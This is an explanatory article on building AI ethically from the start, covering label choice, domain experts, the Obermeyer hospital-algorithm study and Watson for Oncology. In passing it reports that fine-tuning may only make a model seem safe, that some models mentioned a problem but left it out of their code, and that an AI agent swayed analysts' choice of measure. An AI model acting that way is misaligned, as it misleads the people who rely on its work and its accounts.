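# Designing AI ethically from the outset: using domain knowledge and early ethical review to prevent bias and unsafe behaviour

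## What it means to design for fairness and safety from the start

Designing an AI system ethically from the outset means bringing domain knowledge and ethical review into a project before its developers settle the main design choices, in order to prevent bias and unsafe behaviour. Domain knowledge is what people who work in a field, or live with its decisions, know about how it functions, such as why a hospital's records have gaps. In an ethical review, people with the power to require changes or stop the project examine its likely harms. Bias here means that a system systematically treats or serves some groups of people differently in ways its purpose cannot justify. Unsafe behaviour means output or action that can injure people, such as wrong medical advice.

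A company that wants software to sort job applicants has to decide what the software will predict. The ratings that interviewers gave past applicants are a convenient choice. Before the software is built, replacing those ratings with another measure, such as how well people did once hired, means changing one line in a planning document. After launch, the same change means gathering new records for months or years, rebuilding and retesting the software, and telling employers that last year's scores did not mean what they thought.

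*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes an invented case in which an engineer finds that her smile detector misses smiling women more often than smiling men. She adds pictures of women until there are as many as of men, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a hiring program, trained on human ratings, that seldom predicts that a woman will be suitable. He also adds more examples of women, but the program does not improve because the ratings caused the problem and the new examples have the same kind of ratings.

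### How a model comes about, and where harm gets in

Both engineers were using machine learning, in which a training program adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match the recorded answers in many past examples. Developers set an aim, choose the label (the answer the model will learn to predict), assemble the data, train the model, test it and then put it into use.

Problem formulation means turning a broad aim, such as "find good staff", into something specific for a model to predict or do. It can introduce bias even if every record is accurate. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would match that figure but might also reinforce a stereotype. Suresh and Guttag leave it to people, including those the results affect, to judge whether such results are acceptable, because accurate data cannot settle the question. Google changed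 its results to show more women. The choice of aim also affects safety. If a team decides to build a chatbot for general health questions, somebody will ask it about chest pain.

The label, the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, is very often a proxy for what one cares about, such as arrests for crime or grades for success at university. A proxy does lasting damage when the gap between it and reality differs between groups. Random errors do little, because they average out given enough data. Doctors more often miss certain conditions in women when the diagnosis depends on reported pain, so a model trained on recorded diagnoses will tend to underestimate illness in women. Similarly, heavier policing in some neighbourhoods raises arrests there relative to crime. Suresh and Guttag give this as one reason why COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, produced more false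 positives (people rated high risk who did not reoffend) among black defendants than among white ones.

Some notation helps show why the second engineer failed. Let *Y* be the quality one cares about and *Ŷ* the recorded label. The function *t* turns *Y* into *Ŷ*, and the function *s* selects which people end up in the dataset. Collecting more examples changes *s* but not *t*, so if the fault lies in *t*, every new example will have the same fault. Likewise, a better label will not help a group that is missing from the data.

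The usual problem at the data stage is that some groups are missing or have too few examples. About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a widely used research dataset of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it did worse on some categories, such as "bridegroom", when the image came from Pakistan or India. Even with a perfectly proportional sample, a model's predictions can still be uncertain for a group that makes up 5% of the population, because the sample contains few examples of that group.

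Developers can also introduce faults during training by fitting one model to groups that differ. HbA1c, a blood measure used to monitor diabetes, varies with ethnicity and sex in complicated ways, so a single model of diabetic complications may suit no group well, even if the data are balanced. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first go through pretraining, the longest stage, on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adapts them to a task or a style of behaviour. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, warns that a model can pick up harmful knowledge during pretraining, and that fine-tuning it to behave well may only make it appear safe. The people who rate the model's answers during fine-tuning also bring their own values to the task.

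Tests meant to catch these faults can hide them. Commercial face-analysis programs did much worse on darker-skinned women, but their makers had little reason to notice because such women appeared in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common test sets, and an average score can hide errors on so small a group. The choice of measure also matters. Police may care most about not missing a dangerous person, while residents of the district care about false positives, so Suresh and Guttag would have both groups help choose the measure. The police are domain experts, people with trained or professional knowledge of the field in which the system will work. The residents are affected people, those about whom the system makes decisions or who bear its errors, whether or not they use it.

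Finally, people use systems in ways their builders never tested. Courts have used scores meant to predict future crime to help decide how long a sentence should be. Chatbot users may trust a fluent answer that is false. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) lists this kind of misuse as one of three routes to unintended harm, along with careless technical design and failure to consider the people affected. The Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service wrote this British government guidance with the Alan Turing Institute.

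### Where the idea came from

Batya Friedman, of the University of Washington, developed value sensitive design in the 1990s. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, describes three kinds of investigation that a team repeats in turn. In the conceptual investigation, the team identifies whom the design affects, including people who never use it, and which values are at stake. In the empirical investigation, it studies those people through interviews, surveys or experiments. In the technical investigation, it examines which values the technology makes easier or harder to uphold.

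Friedman and her co-workers use cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, as their worked example. They first decided what informed consent online would require: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then compared the two leading web browsers, over five years, against that list. The browsers had gained options, but in 1999, as in 1995, they accepted every cookie by default without telling the user. The team built an alternative into the Mozilla browser and tested it with users. After those trials they added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who are constantly asked for consent start to click without reading.

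The phrase "ethics by design" spread in Europe in the late 2010s, and in 2019 the European Parliament called for it in every deployed AI model. Two EU-funded projects then developed a full method, which the European Commission recommends but does not require for AI projects seeking its research funding. A team starts with six broad values, turns each into requirements for its own system, and turns those into tasks at each stage of the work. For instance, transparency requires that users know they are dealing with a machine, so designers plan a notice, programmers build it, and testers check whether users understood it. The method is based on the view that engineers work better from a list of tasks than from open-ended philosophical questions. That seems right for routine problems, but for unusual ones the method's developers want an ethicist involved near the start.

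Engineers also have a formal standard, IEEE 7000, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. IEEE (2021) describes it as a set of processes for considering ethical values while an organisation explores and develops a concept. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), the version that the International Organization for Standardization adopted, sets out five processes: exploring the context of use, eliciting and ranking values, defining ethical requirements, designing around the risks, and managing transparency. A team should be able to trace a feature of the finished product back to the value behind it. The standard is voluntary and gives no specific guidance on how to make an algorithm fair or private, so a company could follow every process and still choose the interviewers' ratings as its label.

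Writers in this field do not use "by design" consistently. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) distinguish three ideas in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*. *Ethics in design* is the developers' work of thinking through a system's purpose and likely consequences, such as asking whether the interviewers' ratings were fair. *Ethics by design* concerns how the finished system behaves, for example whether the hiring program is blocked from rejecting anyone without a person's approval. *Ethics for designers* covers the codes and rules that developers must follow. By these definitions, much of the European method is ethics in design, regardless of its name.

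Sanderson and colleagues also interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency, asking each to start with the three or four ethical principles most relevant to their work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews and fairness in 10. The study covers only one agency, and some of its fields, such as agriculture, may seldom raise questions of fairness between groups. Still, the gap is some reason to include fairness in a project's list of tasks rather than rely on someone to think of it.

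### Does acting early pay?

The usual argument for starting early is that faults carry over from one stage of development to the next. Catapang holds that bias in the data persists through training into use, which makes late interventions inherently less effective. This is plausible, but Catapang offers no measurements to support it and leaves testing of the proposed framework to later work. People who want a number tend to borrow one from software engineering, where it is accepted almost without question that errors cost far more to fix the longer they remain.

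The American software engineer Barry Boehm reported in 1976 that software errors cost more to fix the later they are found. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* included a chart showing the cost of a fix in large projects rising about a hundredfold before delivery. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced later citations for this effect and found that nearly all led back to that book or to related works. Of the nine sources cited in one published table, only Boehm's book used real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

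They then looked for the effect in 171 commercial software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged the phases in which each error arose and was removed, and the time they spent. Menzies and colleagues divided the time spent on each checking task by the number of errors found. The table gives some of the medians, in minutes per error. Unit tests check single pieces of a program, integration tests check the pieces together, and system tests check the whole.

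| Where the error arose | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Some late fixes did take longer, but fix times varied so much between errors that none of the differences in this table were statistically significant. One difference outside the table was significant. Errors from the planning phase took 24 minutes to fix in unit testing and 8 in an early review, which is a threefold increase, far less than a hundredfold one.

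These were mostly small projects, with a median team of six and a median length of 61 days. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method that aims to remove errors early. The employer of two of the paper's authors developed and promotes this method. The data stop before release. Menzies and colleagues do not say that the effect never occurs, and they allow that in a very large system a bad early decision about the basic structure may still be too expensive to undo. The choice of label in an AI system looks more like such a decision than like a coding slip, though the study did not measure this.

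The hundredfold figure is therefore a poor reason to do ethical work early. A better reason is that a biased program can turn applicants away before anyone fixes it, a harm the study did not count because it measured only developers' time. Some omissions also cannot be corrected later. For example, a company that kept no record of what went into its model cannot explain last year's rejections. For language models, experiments on the timing of safety training provide more direct evidence about the value of early work than old software logs do.

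Early work faces a difficulty known as Collingridge's dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects show only once people use it widely and arrange their affairs around it, and by then many of them have an interest in keeping it as it is.

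Taken literally, this would make control hopeless, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* uses some forty years of environmental and safety regulation to show that control can work. It has worked best where a new technology does harm in a familiar way. For example, chemists can work out what a new engine will emit, even though the engine may change society in ways nobody foresees. Serious aviation accidents are rare and hard to calculate in advance, but control has worked there too because engineers build in several layers of protection. Control has worked less well where the way a technology does harm is new, where the risk depends on how people respond, or where the technology's capabilities are broad and ill-defined.

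Some harms from AI are easier to foresee than others. Biased proxy labels are a familiar cause of harm, and a team can look for them before writing any code. It is harder to predict the harms of a general-purpose language model, because users keep finding new tasks for it, or of a risk score whose effect depends on how a judge reads it. A review on paper won't find every problem in systems like these, but a review held after the contracts are in place may find a problem that nobody is willing to fix.

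Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, trusted reversible decisions more than better prediction. In the hiring case, that might mean keeping the old procedure available, storing the records that a different label would need, and piloting the system on a limited set of real cases before full use. Friedman's team thought hard about consent before building anything, but found the sixth criterion only through trials with users. Early work therefore has to include planning for later checks, above all deciding before launch who will examine the system in use and who has the power to withdraw it.

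## Deciding whether to build and what the system should predict

Suppose a hospital group can give extra nursing and appointments to a few hundred patients with complicated illnesses, and wants software to help choose them. Before anyone collects data, the team has to work out whether a prediction would improve that choice and, if so, a prediction of what. A sensible order of work is:

1. State the decision to improve, who makes it now, and what a better decision would look like.
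2. Ask whether a prediction would help, and what else might.
3. List the recorded quantities that could serve as the label.
4. Ask domain experts and affected people how each record comes about and whose cases it distorts.
5. Train a model on each plausible label and compare the people each model selects.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers questions that an outside assessor can ask an organisation's leaders at this stage, covering whether they formally assessed the system's value, which benefits and risks they weighed, whom they consulted and how they used the answers. A question about non-AI alternatives appears only among the optional follow-ups, but it belongs near the top because an alternative may be cheaper or do more good. For programs that look for the people in greatest need, *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses a case study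 of long-term unemployment to work out when better predictions help more than screening more people. The hospital group could make a similar comparison, since the money for software could pay for nurses instead.

### Whether a prediction would help

An accurate prediction of an outcome does not always help an institution change it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a college that correctly predicts a student will drop out. If she is leaving because she is moving to another city, extra tutoring will not keep her. The paper also cites research in which reminding defendants of their court dates was enough to reduce missed hearings. A court that only tries to predict which defendants will fail to appear may overlook this option.

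Past decisions also affect the records a model learns from. Child-welfare workers who take calls about possible neglect want to know how much danger a child would be in if nobody stepped in. But the records include many children whose families got help, and some of those children came to no harm because of it. A model trained on all the records can therefore rate the children who most need help as low-risk.

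In symbols, let *X* be what the worker knows about the case, and let *T* be 1 if the agency stepped in and 0 if it did not. *Y* is the recorded outcome and *Y*(0) is the outcome the child would have had without intervention. The worker needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without intervention for a case like this one. Training on all the records gives E[*Y* | *X*], which mixes children who got help with children who did not. Under two main conditions there is a simple repair:

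E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0]

In words, the team trains only on the cases that the agency left alone. This works only if the agency left some cases of every sort alone and *X* includes everything that influenced both the agency's decision and the child's outcome. The team cannot check the second condition statistically, so it has to ask the workers whether they acted on anything they never wrote down, such as something they heard in a caller's voice.

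Data scientists now often use language models for this kind of work. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment. When the request gave no hint of the problem, the six older models never addressed it in child welfare or healthcare. The five newer models addressed it in 23% of child-welfare answers, 2% of healthcare answers and 78% of employment answers. In 57% of their child-welfare answers, the newer models mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not address it in the code.

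When Zhang and Coston spelled out the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, 99–100% of the answers were right. For the newer models, a fairly simple account of how the decision affects outcomes was enough, and a domain expert can write that without knowing any statistics. Without such an account, a team may end up using a label that nobody really chose. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts picked the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

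### Comparing labels in a hospital program

The best evidence on the choice of label comes from a program much like the hospital group's. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied commercial software that American health systems use to find patients for extra care. Wang and colleagues identify it as Optum's ImpactPro. At the hospital in the study, patients scoring in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

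The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. Cost was a proxy label for need. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the score for automatic entry, black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

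The cause was that black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients can find it harder to travel to a clinic or get time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite research on black patients' lower trust in the health system and on doctors' biased perceptions of them. A clinic nurse, or a patient who had missed appointments because there was no bus, could have explained much of this before anyone trained a model.

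To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same inputs and training method but different labels. One model predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

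| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of black patients among those selected. The share of total costs captured fell by 4.4 percentage points, about a quarter of what the cost model had captured. That might matter to an insurer looking only for expensive patients, but a program meant to keep ill people out of hospital loses almost nothing, because the share of avoidable costs captured fell by half a percentage point while the share of chronic conditions rose by more than four.

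Obermeyer and colleagues express the comparison as a test for label-choice bias, the bias that comes from training on one label rather than another:

p[*B* | *R* > τ] = p[*B* | *R*′ > τ]

*R* is the score from a model trained on one label, and *R*′ is the score from a model trained on another. The cut-off τ marks a high-risk group of similar size under each score, and *B* means the patient is black. If the equation holds, black patients make up the same share of the high-risk group under either label. It doesn't hold here, because the shares were 14.1% and 26.7%.

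A failure shows that the choice of label matters, but not which label is better, because one group may really be sicker. To decide which is better, the team has to check whether patients with equal scores are equally ill. A count of chronic conditions is a better guide to illness than a bill is, but it is still a proxy because it leaves out undiagnosed conditions.

Checking the model against its own label would not have revealed the problem, because the software looked fair when measured by cost. At the median score, black patients' care cost $5,147 the next year and white patients' care cost $4,995. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl warn in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (2024) that trying to make a model fairer as measured by a biased label, such as by fitting a separate model for each group, can make it less fair in reality.

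Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the software's maker, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the maker then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the data, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This was a recalculation on existing records, and the researchers do not report any change in patients' care, though they hoped the maker would use a better label in a later version.

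There were sound reasons to predict cost. Part of the program's aim was to save money, and sicker patients do cost more on average. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar models on cost. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. These organisations have medical knowledge, so having experts on hand clearly does not ensure that anyone questions the label. Somebody has to ask them a specific question, such as which patients are sicker than one would expect from their bills.

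Doctors also did not correct for the label once the software was in use. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were black. Picking patients at random among those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

### How teams arrive at a label

Few teams list the possible labels and compare them. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, report on six months of fieldwork in 2017, during which one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads.

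The business staff agreed that a good lead was one that brought a dealer business, which they took to mean someone the dealer would finance. Dealers had different rules, so the task became matching each person with a willing dealer. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of its leads and only as ranges. The business analysts pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of being financed, and the task became predicting who was above 500. Many people were in the range from 476 to 525, where the label was uncertain, and the models did little better than chance. The company eventually halted the project.

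Each step was a reasonable response to missing data, but together they changed who counted as a good customer. Someone with a score of 450 was a good lead under the matching plan for any dealer willing to lend to them, but a bad lead for every dealer under the last plan. Passi and Barocas saw a similar pattern in other projects at the company, and concluded that teams rarely consider ethics explicitly when they make such choices.

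They also describe three ways a label can lead to unfair results, and a team can ask its experts about each. The quality the label measures may be more common in some groups than in others, in which case an employer should look for another label that serves the business as well with a smaller gap between groups. The records may be less accurate for some groups, as arrest records are. Or the available data may predict the outcome better for some groups than for others. If the label depends on people's judgement, the team also needs to know how much those people agree.

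*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in healthcare and education about choosing what a model should predict. The data scientists weighed a possible label on five criteria: whether it measured the right thing, how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what data and staff it would need, and whether it would work in other places. They were often strict about prediction and flexible about whether the label measured the right thing. One decided whether to continue a project using a fixed cut-off of 0.7 for AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

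Some of this flexibility was sensible. A data scientist working on an online mathematics tutor accepted an imperfect measure because more tests would have taken up class time and little depended on the result. Choosing a measure out of habit was harder to justify. Another data scientist suggested that a model to inform university admissions should predict whether a student's college grades would average above 3.0, because other teams had done so. A third built an essay-scoring tool around the field's most prominent measure of accuracy and found that the more accurate model never gave the top mark, which some students rewrote their essays dozens of times trying to get.

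All fifteen had graduate training related to their field or at least a year's work in it, so ignorance of the field does not explain these choices. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that accuracy is held to a strict standard because it fits into a single number, whereas judging what a label measures takes several kinds of evidence. A team could narrow that gap by setting a numerical limit for the label too. The hospital group might reject any label if, at the same score, one group of patients has noticeably more chronic conditions than another.

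### The case for not building

If no label passes, the team may have nothing to build. Wang and colleagues go further and argue that not building should be the default for one broad class of systems. They call this class predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, then studied eight closely, including COMPAS, ImpactPro and a tool that scores families for child-welfare investigations.

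They raise seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The label may not match the goal.
- The people the system judges may differ from those in its training data.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Errors may fall unevenly on different groups, and technical fixes cannot settle which kind of fairness to prefer.
- People have little chance to contest a decision.
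- People change their behaviour to suit the score.

They cite two examples of the limits of prediction. In one study, a simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. The other example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its maker claimed a score of at least 0.76 on the accuracy measure the data scientist used for his cut-off, but researchers later measured 0.63.

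Wang and colleagues expect new systems to have the same faults, because each objection arises from an ordinary step in building such a model. They think developers should have to show otherwise, and supply 27 questions for them to answer. The standard of justification should be highest when a government uses the system, when people cannot avoid the decision, and when the decision can impose a burden such as jail, while a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday needs little justification.

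The evidence for such a general claim is uneven. Wang and colleagues chose their eight cases because the decisions were serious and the tools widespread, so the cases are not a representative sample. For the life-insurance tool, they have only partial or circumstantial evidence on each of the seven objections, which they attribute largely to companies' secrecy. They called predictive optimization systems "presumptively illegitimate" in their 2023 draft, but in the abstract of the version published in 2024 they say that predictive optimization fails on its own terms. Despite these doubts, it is still reasonable to ask developers to answer the questions, since those who have thought through the choice of label should be able to answer most of them anyway.

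They also suggest alternatives. An institution can remove the shortage that made it rank people, or hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. It can also set priorities by category, as American authorities did with the first COVID-19 vaccines. Age was a major factor because it predicted the risk of death, but health workers were also vaccinated early, partly in recognition of the risks they had taken. People could understand the rules, argue about them and work out roughly when their turn would come, all of which would have been harder if each person had been given a risk score.

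Public records contain few examples of a team stopping early. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, found 91 abandoned AI systems in a public database of incidents. Developers or users had dropped 85% of them after deployment and 5% at the proposal stage. An incident database will miss most projects that are cancelled privately, so these figures do not show how often companies decide against building.

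Chappidi and Singh also reviewed research and journalism for the reasons behind such decisions. The reasons fell into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from staff or the public, technical problems, company politics, lack of resources and the law. CarCorp stopped because its models did not work. One technical reason on their list is that developers could not measure what they wanted to predict, and Amsterdam's model for welfare checks also had an unreliable label. Someone who doubts a project on ethical grounds may therefore be more persuasive if they show that it has no reliable label.

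### Compared with what?

The main reply is that without a model, somebody will still make the decision, and may make it less well. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht argues this in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, a response to a book by Narayanan and Kapoor, who also co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* with two others. He wants people to judge a model against the process it would replace. He says human decisions are inconsistent and biased, and hard to correct because people rarely know why they made them. He cites the Obermeyer study in support because researchers found the bias in the software and largely removed it, which would be hard to do with a thousand doctors.

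Research on bail gives him some support. Blog of the APA's *The use of algorithms in society* (2023) describes work by Jon Kleinberg and others that compared judges' decisions on releasing defendants before trial with those of an algorithm. It gives bias and noise, meaning inconsistency between similar cases, as reasons people often predict less well than statistical rules. Conversable Economist's *The benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on findings that algorithms did better than 90% of judges but worse than the top 10%. The best judges seem to have used information that the algorithm did not have, and a team might learn what it was by interviewing them.

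Solove and Matsumi (2024) call the general reply the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic. They think machines decide in a fundamentally different way from people, often keep the bias, and are least suited to decisions that call for moral judgement. Comparing judges with software also requires a recorded outcome to score both against. If that record is distorted, as arrest records are, the comparison favours software trained on the same record.

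Inzlicht is right that a biased model can be easier to repair than a biased profession, but the repair in his example depended on Obermeyer and colleagues having access to the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. Makers of commercial tools seldom give outsiders that access. Health systems across the country had been using the software without correcting the fault.

Inzlicht agrees with Wang and colleagues more than their papers' titles suggest. He counts a weighted score calculated by hand as an algorithm, and recommends one for graduate admissions. Wang and colleagues accept that well-designed formulas of this kind can match machine learning on many tasks. Inzlicht rejects lotteries for parole but allows that they might suit research grants, while Wang and colleagues doubt that lotteries suit bail. Much of their disagreement is about complex models whose workings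 the people affected cannot inspect.

The hospital group should therefore compare the model with both a simple published rule and its doctors' current choices, and judge all three by their effects on patients' health. If the model does best, the group can still set a date to reconsider it. For public bodies, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests a sunset clause that requires an evaluation after, say, three years, and calls for them to consider abolishing a system if its results are disappointing.

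## Choosing domain experts and drawing out what they know

The hospital group's data scientists lack the knowledge to answer many of its questions, such as which patients are sicker than their bills suggest. Several kinds of people each know part of the answer, and much of what they know is so routine that they rarely put it into words. The team has to choose whom to ask, draw out what they know, and check it, because experts can be wrong.

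### Whom to ask

| Whom to ask | What they tend to know | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners, such as doctors | Which facts change a decision, and which cases are exceptions | People who never reach them |
| Researchers | How a measure behaves across many hospitals | How this hospital fills in its records |
| Front-line staff, such as nurses and billing clerks | Why a field is blank, and which codes staff use as shortcuts | What happens to patients years later |
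| Affected people, such as patients and their families | Why they stay away, and what an error costs them | How the hospital handles other people's cases |

Different people know different things about a missed appointment. A billing clerk knows that it produces no insurance claim, so in the claims data the patient looks the same as someone who was healthy and needed no care. A doctor can say which patients are in danger if they miss one, and a researcher may know whether missed appointments in other places predict emergency admissions. Only the patient knows why she missed it, for example because her employer changed her shift.

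Seniority is a poor guide to choosing experts, so the team should include people who do the work every week. A head of department may describe the official procedure accurately without knowing that the night staff stopped following it a year ago.

No single number of experts suits every project, but some arithmetic shows why one or two is seldom enough. If a fraction *p* of the nurses know about a quirk in the records, the chance that at least one of *n* nurses picked at random knows about it is

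1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one nurse in five knows a particular fact, the chance of interviewing at least one who knows it is 36% with two nurses, 67% with five and 89% with ten. These figures assume that the nurses' knowledge is independent. Ten nurses from one ward share the same habits, so the tenth adds little. It makes sense to spread the first interviews across sites, shifts and types of patient, then continue until several in a row add nothing new.

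### Ways of drawing knowledge out

A nurse who knows about a quirk in the records may not mention it if the team only asks her to describe her job. **Observing the work** can uncover it. A developer sits with the people who create the records, notes where they depart from the written procedure, and asks why while they still remember. The developer then compares what happened with what was recorded. At a reception desk, this might reveal that staff enter "declined" when no interpreter is available.

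**Walking through past cases** brings out judgement that observers cannot see:

1. Choose some ordinary cases and some in which the outcome surprised people.
2. Give the expert the information in the order it originally arrived, and hold back the outcome.
3. At each decision, ask what the expert notices, what else it could mean, and what would change their mind.
4. Reveal the outcome and ask what was missing from the record.

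Holding back the outcome matters because people who know how a case ended tend to think the signs were obvious.

When experts must estimate something that nobody has measured, the team can use the **Delphi method**, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Suppose a dozen clinicians estimate how many of every hundred patients with kidney disease have no diagnosis on record. Each answers alone and gives reasons. An organiser sends everyone the middle answer, the range and the reasons, without names, and each person then revises or defends their estimate. The rounds stop when the answers settle. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior nurse to disagree with a senior consultant. The group can still agree on a wrong estimate, and a lasting disagreement may mean that two hospitals keep their records differently.

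Experts and developers can also **write criteria together** for what a good output contains. Each person works alone to score a few real outputs against the draft criteria. The group then compares scores and rewrites any criterion that people understood differently. For chatbots, these criteria can become a rubric for scoring a model's answers.

### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

These methods take time that experts may not have. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a team at a private American university that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. A researcher joined the team in the summer of 2025. The paper draws on 70.8 hours of observation over 12 weeks, and on interviews with the three developers and with the teaching specialists who served as domain experts.

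The team wanted examples of good consultations to fine-tune its model and judge the model's answers. It first hoped to record real meetings at the university's teaching centre, but recording could have changed the conversations and discouraged lecturers from coming. It then staged a few conversations with four participants, but the transcripts needed heavy editing and did not resemble the way people type to a chatbot. Finally, the team built a simulator that generated a lecturer's questions, and 18 paid experts typed replies in their own time. This produced more than 130 dialogues.

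The experts' dialogues were useful for testing, but the team judged them too few and too similar for fine-tuning, so it generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them. The team didn't have time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly and checked only the trained model's output. If the experts' dialogues left out some kind of teaching problem, the synthetic ones probably did too, much as extra examples with the same biased ratings could not fix the hiring program.

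The experts also got tired. One could manage only two or three dialogues at a time before the questions began to repeat, and looked for unusual questions to stay interested. This could leave the data with too few of the everyday questions that lecturers ask most. The same expert suggested speaking the answers instead of typing them.

The developers first based their criteria for judging the chatbot on online advice about good teaching consultations, but the result was too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts edited the draft, compared the chatbot's answers with scores from a language model acting as a judge, and tried the chatbot themselves. Some found it hard to remember that they were assessing the criteria, not the chatbot. They couldn't immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores, so they made mostly small edits. One expert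 asked for that kind of live testing, and another wanted to see the draft beforehand, which would have taken the team almost no effort.

The team had also planned for experts to rate the chatbot's answers, but the experts found it tedious to read whole conversations and justify every score. The developers took over the rating, believing they now had a reasonable sense of what the experts would say. They also used the model judge, although its scores could shift when they changed its instructions. If nearly every answer got a perfect score on a criterion, they considered dropping that criterion because it did not help them tell two models apart. This is sensible when comparing models, but it is risky for safety tests because a chatbot that protects lecturers' confidences in every test this month may fail after the next update.

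Some experts were uneasy about putting their knowledge into training data. One felt the simulator was trying to take the consultant's job, and said, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks". Most doubted that a chatbot could do all their work, since lecturers come to them with problems that could damage a career. They took part largely because they trusted their own university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a business. Szymanski and colleagues recommend consent forms that state whether contributions will be used for training, testing or the finished product. They also suggest agreements that limit reuse, and regular reviews in which experts see what the team has made from their work.

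The study shows how quickly a team that values expert advice can start to replace it with its own guesses. It covers only one team and ends before the chatbot's launch, so it leaves open how much the experts improved the product.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM had far more money and worked with some of the best-known cancer doctors in the United States, but it also relied on invented examples. In 2012 it agreed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to train Watson for Oncology, software that recommends cancer treatments. By 2018, 230 hospitals were using it. That year the medical news site STAT obtained parts of two internal presentations that Andrew Norden, deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division, had given in 2017. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reported that IBM's specialists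 and customers had found multiple examples of unsafe advice.

One or two doctors trained Watson for each type of cancer, a couple of dozen in total according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Doctors at the hospital devised hypothetical patients as training cases, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Nobody used statistical advice to decide how many cases Watson needed. As a result, Watson's recommendations followed these doctors' own preferences, which sometimes differed from national guidelines.

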